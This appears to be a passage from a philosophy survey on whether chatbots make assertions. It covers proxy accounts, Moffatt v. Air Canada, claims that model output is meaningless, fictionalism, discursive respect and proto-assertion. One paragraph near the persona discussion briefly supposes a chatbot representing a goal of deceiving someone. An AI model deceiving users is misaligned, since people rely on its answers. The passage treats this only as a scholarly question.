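In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) turn this concern into a test of whether a system can assert. The system must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and suitable further training may give a language model's outputs this function. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

Williams and Bayne report three conditions for sanctioning a speaker: hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. We can keep a tally of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to such judgements, since human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility is not bad for chatbots.

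To show why it matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it. They suggest that losing credibility is probably bad for a system only if it is conscious or cares about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

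"Care" could mean several things here. Suppose a chatbot had a communicative objective in Green and Michel's sense, and represented the passenger's believing the truth about her ticket as something to bring about. If passengers stopped believing the chatbot, it would fail to achieve that objective. The thermometer has no such objective. If failing in this way is enough to make a loss of credibility bad for a system, a machine that met Green and Michel's conditions might also meet Butlin and Viebahn's. If the loss has to *matter* to the system in some richer way, RobotCop, the police robot that Green and Michel imagine, could have beliefs and objectives and still be unable to assert.

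Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. If a railway's chatbot tells a passenger that a ticket is valid, the railway may have asserted this, though on their view the chatbot has asserted nothing. Passengers can sanction the railway because it has plenty to lose, even if they can't sanction its chatbot. For Green and Michel, the machine itself performs the speech act on its principal's behalf.

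### A chatbot that is still learning

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that there is often no principal to take the responsibility. Löhr starts from the fact that what we owe one another through speech is personal. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, and you go there and find it shut, I owe an explanation to you and normally to no one else.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that adapts to its owner. The manual warns that it will make mistakes and may need a year to learn. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology, and Löhr accepts that Alexa is a proxy in that case. But if Alexa tells you that the sun is shining when it isn't, or says it will turn on the oven at six and doesn't, Amazon's technicians will find no fault, because a device that is still learning is supposed to make some mistakes.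 Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but Löhr thinks it doesn't answer for each remark, which it could neither control nor predict. Alexa doesn't seem able to answer for them either. So either we broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or we admit that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

Freiman and Miller discuss a similar worry from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A thermometer's makers vouch for its general reliability, but not for the reading of 38.2°C that Sam gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. Freiman and Miller reply with the example of a constable who asks how his wife, Betty, is. She shouts "I'm fine" to a neighbour, and two other people relay the message to the constable. The messengers vouch only for passing it on correctly, but the constable still learns from testimony that Betty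 is well, because she vouches for what she said. When a chatbot composes a new answer, there may be no one who vouches for it in this way.

Green and Michel have a better reply. They count a chatbot's output as a proxy speech act only when it falls within the principal's commitments, and Amazon has made no commitment about whether the sun is shining on your street. If nobody asserted that it was, Alexa may still have verbally signalled it, so Löhr's second option is less mysterious than it looks.

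They could add that control and foresight matter more for blame than for commitment. The clerk with the misprinted fare table may be blameless, but the passenger got a wrong answer and is still owed a correction. A company could likewise owe its customer a correction even if it didn't foresee the sentence its chatbot produced. Bart is answerable for Lisa's purchase even though he doesn't know which brand of flour she will choose.

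A drawback of this reply is that much of what a personal assistant tells its owner would have no asserter, even though the owner would naturally say "Alexa told me it was sunny." But the reply barely affects the railway's case, because the company deployed its chatbot to answer questions about its own tickets.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The passenger's case resembles a real one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto,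 applied within the 90 days, and didn't get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether from the chatbot or a static page. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

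In 2013 Nickel imagined a similar dispute, in which an airline's automated ticket seller missed a price rise and the airline then denied that the machine's sales were binding. The Air Canada result also fits the proxy account, since the company answered for what its chatbot told a customer. It favours the broader reading of a proxy's remit too, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the company's actual policy.

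But Rivers didn't reason as Green and Michel do. He never asked whether the chatbot had objectives, and he noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A static page would have led to the same result. If anything, it was Air Canada that wanted to treat the chatbot as a representative, hoping to escape liability.

The legal question also differed from the philosophical one. Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot thoroughly, the claim could have failed even if the chatbot had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. A court can therefore decide who pays without deciding who asserted what. Rivers also left open whether a term in the airline's contract could have protected it, because Air Canada described its terms without producing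 them.

### When the provider disclaims accuracy

Suppose the passenger had instead asked a general-purpose chatbot whose provider's terms warned users that its answers might be false and that they should not rely on them. The railway never authorised this chatbot to speak for it. The provider has no say over train tickets and has expressly declined to vouch for the answer. Williams and Bayne treat the lack of a clear principal as an objection to proxy accounts in general. For Green and Michel, it means that their argument doesn't apply, so the chatbot may have verbally signalled that the ticket was valid without anyone asserting it.

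Freiman and Miller could still call the answer a quasi-assertion if the provider designed the chatbot to answer as a person would and users held it to similar standards. The disclaimer makes the second condition harder to judge, because it contradicts the expectations the design encourages.

If the same software ran on the railway's website, it would have a principal. Similarly, a press officer speaks for her employer at work but not at a dinner party. If the railway copied the provider's disclaimer into its own small print, it might limit how much money a misled passenger could recover, depending on the law. But the railway would find it much harder to show that it had told her nothing, since it had put the chatbot there to tell passengers whether their tickets were valid.

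## Whether chatbot speech is fiction, meaningless or a partial form of assertion

Some philosophers and linguists think that chatbot text is meaningless. The views compared so far assume that a chatbot's words mean what they would mean on a printed notice. Green and Michel rely on this assumption more than most, because on their account a machine verbally signals the information its sentence encodes, and a meaningless sentence encodes none. If chatbot text is meaningless, the words on the passenger's screen didn't mean that her ticket was valid on the 18:10, so nobody told her that it was.

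### The case that the words mean nothing

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), is the best-known early version of the view that chatbot speech is meaningless. It argues that people are so used to finding intentions behind language that they find them even where there are none. On this view, text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", so the meaning readers see in it is an illusion.

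Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make an argument of this kind in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Its premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Her remark is true as the others understand it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means.

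They argue that the speaker's intention matters for all words, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so the speaker's intention has to settle which conventions she is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her thought about the car explains why she says "boot".

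The second premise rests on how language models work. Software cuts text into tokens, chosen for efficient processing rather than meaning, and gives each one a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model that learned from them would produce the same output.

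They conclude that chatbot text has only "ersatz meaning". In their view, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation we are likely to learn most from. We can therefore learn from a meaningless answer that, for example, bats are mammals.

The point about "bat" holds only for the first stage of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model then represents each word differently depending on the words around it. Training pushes the representation of "racket" in one direction near "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". There is strong evidence that models distinguish word senses this way.

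The English* example proves less than it seems to, because a photocopier would also treat English and English* books alike. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, since they preserve what the author meant. A process that doesn't respond to meaning can therefore produce meaningful output. But a chatbot composes new sentences, so someone still has to show that words keep their meaning when it recombines them.

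### Words without a speaker's intention

Green thinks language models produce real words with their usual linguistic meaning. He accuses Bender and colleagues of inferring a lack of linguistic meaning from a lack of speaker meaning. Someone who utters a Swahili sentence without understanding it can still say something true. Uttering a sentence this way is only a phatic act, which requires sensitivity to grammar, and Green cites strong evidence that language models have this sensitivity.

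The philosopher Steffen Koch had reached a similar conclusion about names, arguing that "Obama" in a chatbot's output refers to Obama because engineers build the model to use words just as its training texts do. Green doubts that models use words just as people do, and prefers an argument that also covers words such as "not" and "must", which don't name anything. He adds that if the training texts use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, the name may be ambiguous in the model's output. The same could be true of "bat", but an ambiguous sentence still has meaning.

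None of this shows that chatbots assert anything. Green says he will "remain agnostic" about whether language models perform illocutionary acts, and he avoids the question of whether they understand language. His 2022 paper with Michel likewise didn't claim that any existing machine could assert things. Green is wary of ascribing goals to language models, but phatic acts don't require goals. "The metal is not warm enough" means one thing to someone keeping a plate of food warm and another to an ironworker, and he doesn't expect a model to settle which it means.

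His reply works better against Bender and colleagues than against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue for the link between linguistic meaning and intentions instead of assuming it. They could say that the person reciting Swahili does have a relevant intention, which is to use the words as Swahili speakers do.

Stone and Stojnić answer them more directly by appealing to slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats". She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet she loses the point because what she said was false. They think her utterance counts as the word "rats" because of the process that selected it from her vocabulary, together with the word's history among earlier speakers. Chatbots also select words through such a process, and the history of those words runs back through the training texts. Similarly, a chess program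 makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

They also think that grammar determines much of what others attribute to the speaker's intention. People balk at the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, but "her" seems to refer to Reagan. If the speaker's intention fixed the reference, the sentence should sound fine.

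A critic could reply that the quiz contestant at least intended to speak English. But it's unclear why this background has to be an intention when a design is enough for the chess program. The railway deployed its chatbot to answer passengers in their own language, and "your" can refer to this passenger just as "you" in a bank's form letter refers to a customer the letter's designers never met. The ticket sentence therefore probably had its ordinary meaning, and it was false.

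Stone and Stojnić leave open whether chatbots mean or assert anything, but they give a reason to doubt that chatbots even aim to express a particular proposition. Training rewards particular texts, and it might reward a model for producing "yes" regardless of which proposition that affirmed. This would count against chatbots having objectives in Green and Michel's sense, as well as intentions. But what training rewards can differ from what the resulting system represents, just as people have aims other than leaving descendants even though natural selection favoured ancestors who left them.

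### Chatbots as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot text is literally meaningless but denies that its users must be confused. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe, as the philosopher Kendall Walton describes such games. A prop in these games is an object whose real features determine what the players are supposed to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, even if the person who grew the banana never intended it to represent one. Mallory treats the chatbot's text as a prop, so the passenger is supposed to imagine that a character has told her that her ticket is valid.

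Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It mostly turned people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and who may not want a colleague watching.

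We can also learn about the world from some games of make-believe. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where the town is. A pocket calculator has no intentions and doesn't know what numerals are, but we treat it as answering our questions. We gain knowledge from it because its marks reliably match the correct answers. A Ouija board supports a similar game but isn't reliable. When a friend reports that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", we can ignore the fiction that Siri says things and still learn when the film starts.

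Mallory can accept that the passenger relied on the chatbot when she boarded a train, because people also rely on calculators. Her belief about the ticket could be real even if the conversation was make-believe. Her complaint is harder to explain. She seriously objects that somebody told her something false, whereas children who pretend that the floor is lava don't demand compensation for burns. Mallory could treat her objection as a complaint about a faulty instrument, as if the railway had lent her a broken calculator. The railway might then owe her money, but she would be wrong to say that anyone had told her anything.

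He does allow that some users are deluded, such as people who argue with a Twitter bot, believing it is human. The passenger doesn't fit that description well, because she knows she is using a chatbot, but she doesn't seem to be pretending either. She may have just read a sentence and believed it. If the sentence had its ordinary meaning, she could understand it without a game of make-believe.

A narrower fictionalism could avoid this objection by holding that a chatbot's words are meaningful and only the act of telling is make-believe, as when an actor playing Hamlet speaks of Yorick. Mallory also limits his theory to the chatbots of his time and allows that later systems might have intentions.

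Later fictionalists have written more about companionship. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss what we imagine artificial agents are doing when we aren't looking at them. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider make-believe accounts of chatbots that seem to care about their users, amid worries about emotional dependency and exploitation. Pretence is more plausible with companion chatbots than with a railway's ticketing chatbot, because few passengers imagine what the ticketing chatbot does when they aren't using it.

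Another version concerns what the model does rather than what the user imagines. According to *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026), the personas language models take on are fictional characters the models generate, and researchers should distinguish a character's properties from the model's. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposing view that such characters really have minds, which last through a conversation.

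This dispute complicates the search for a chatbot's objectives. A novelist can represent a villain's plan to deceive someone without planning to deceive anyone herself. Even if researchers found that the chatbot represented a goal of getting the passenger to believe the ticket sentence, they would still have to work out whether the goal was the system's own or belonged only to a helpful character it was writing.

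### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't assert even if they have beliefs. He is interested in assertion as a way of passing on knowledge by giving one's word, which at its best is a joint effort. A cooperative speaker has what he calls *discursive respect*: she is disposed to give her partner's conversational goal proper weight and to act accordingly. His argument is, in outline:

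1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers.
3. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. Therefore, present-day language models can't assert.

Almotahari defends step 2 by considering what we owe chatbots. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who doesn't return the other's respect is free-riding. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same, but we don't. You owe a ticket clerk an apology or an explanation if you walk away while he is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close its window while it is replying. Almotahari suggests that this is because a chatbot can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes,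 such as feeling belittled.

But this suggestion weakens the argument. His definition of discursive respect mentions only a disposition to weigh a partner's goals and act on them. A system could have that disposition and still be impossible to hurt, and then we might owe it nothing even though it cooperated with us. He already accepts that we can have discursive respect for young children without their owing it to us, because the adult has to do more of the work. An invulnerable machine could be the reverse case, showing us respect that we don't owe it in return.

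He could insist that speech without mutual obligations isn't assertion in his technical sense. In the everyday sense, he allows, any broadly declarative speech act counts, including a young child's. Green and Michel count the Missouri tax letter as an assertion even if its author didn't care how the taxpayer came to believe it. If such a letter falls outside the best cases of cooperative conversation, he and they partly mean different things by "assertion".

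Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether language models know what their sentences mean. Understanding what it is to win at chess involves knowing how the aim of winning guides play, and he thinks understanding truth similarly involves knowing how truth guides assertion. A model that can't have discursive respect would lack this knowledge. The ticket sentence could still keep its linguistic meaning, just as the Swahili sentence keeps its meaning even if someone doesn't understand it.

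### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne look for a position between treating chatbots as full asserters and denying that they assert at all. Chatbots defend and retract their claims, and switch between informing, joking and telling stories. But it is doubtful that they fully understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what others think, or are subject to the norms of assertion.

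Williams and Bayne reject fictionalism because, on that view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop. Mallory compares chatbots' progress to that of video games, where today's characters have more expressive faces than Pac-Man but are no more real. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots have also become more like human speakers in substance.

Their case against proxy accounts includes a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on the principal's assertion, whereas a chatbot that composes its own answers seems to do more. A proxy with more freedom makes assertions about what the principal believes, but she then needs the mental abilities that any asserter needs, so a chatbot acting as this kind of proxy would need them too.

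Green and Michel can accept most of this, since they too require RobotCop, their imaginary police robot, to have beliefs and objectives. But when RobotCop tells the driver what he owes, it doesn't have to be talking about anybody's beliefs.

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with young children's speech. When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", she seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her words and have little grasp of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*. It has only some features of assertion, or has them in a limited form, and is related to assertion roughly as toddling is to walking. It differs from Freiman and Miller's quasi-assertion, which Williams and Bayne read as a kind of assertion.

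Green and Michel think chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters, though with different strengths. A chatbot may partly understand "red" from how people use the word, as a blind person can. It may also have states that resemble beliefs. They describe an experiment in which researchers made a model treat false statements as true by shifting its internal activity in a particular direction. Butlin and Viebahn's self-calibrating thermometer responds to correction, but it can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story, so it has too few of the relevant features to count as a proto-asserter.

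Green and Michel's objection to Nickel's degrees also applies here, because they hold that asserting, promising and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne reply that a child would then have to go from having no ability to perform speech acts to having it fully at a single point.

The two sides may be talking about different things. It's plausible that the *ability* to assert develops gradually, but it doesn't follow that a particular assertion can be partial. Someone can be halfway to learning how betting works, but it would be odd to say that she has half placed a bet, even if it is sometimes unclear whether she has placed one. A guess commits a speaker to less than an assertion does, but it is still a complete speech act. A chatbot might likewise be performing a complete but weaker speech act, such as a guess, rather than partly asserting something.

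Calling the chatbot a proto-asserter also doesn't settle whom the passenger should complain to. If a ticket clerk let his toddler answer passengers' questions, and a passenger missed her train because of a wrong answer, she would complain to the clerk. Whether the child could assert anything wouldn't matter, because the clerk had let the child answer.
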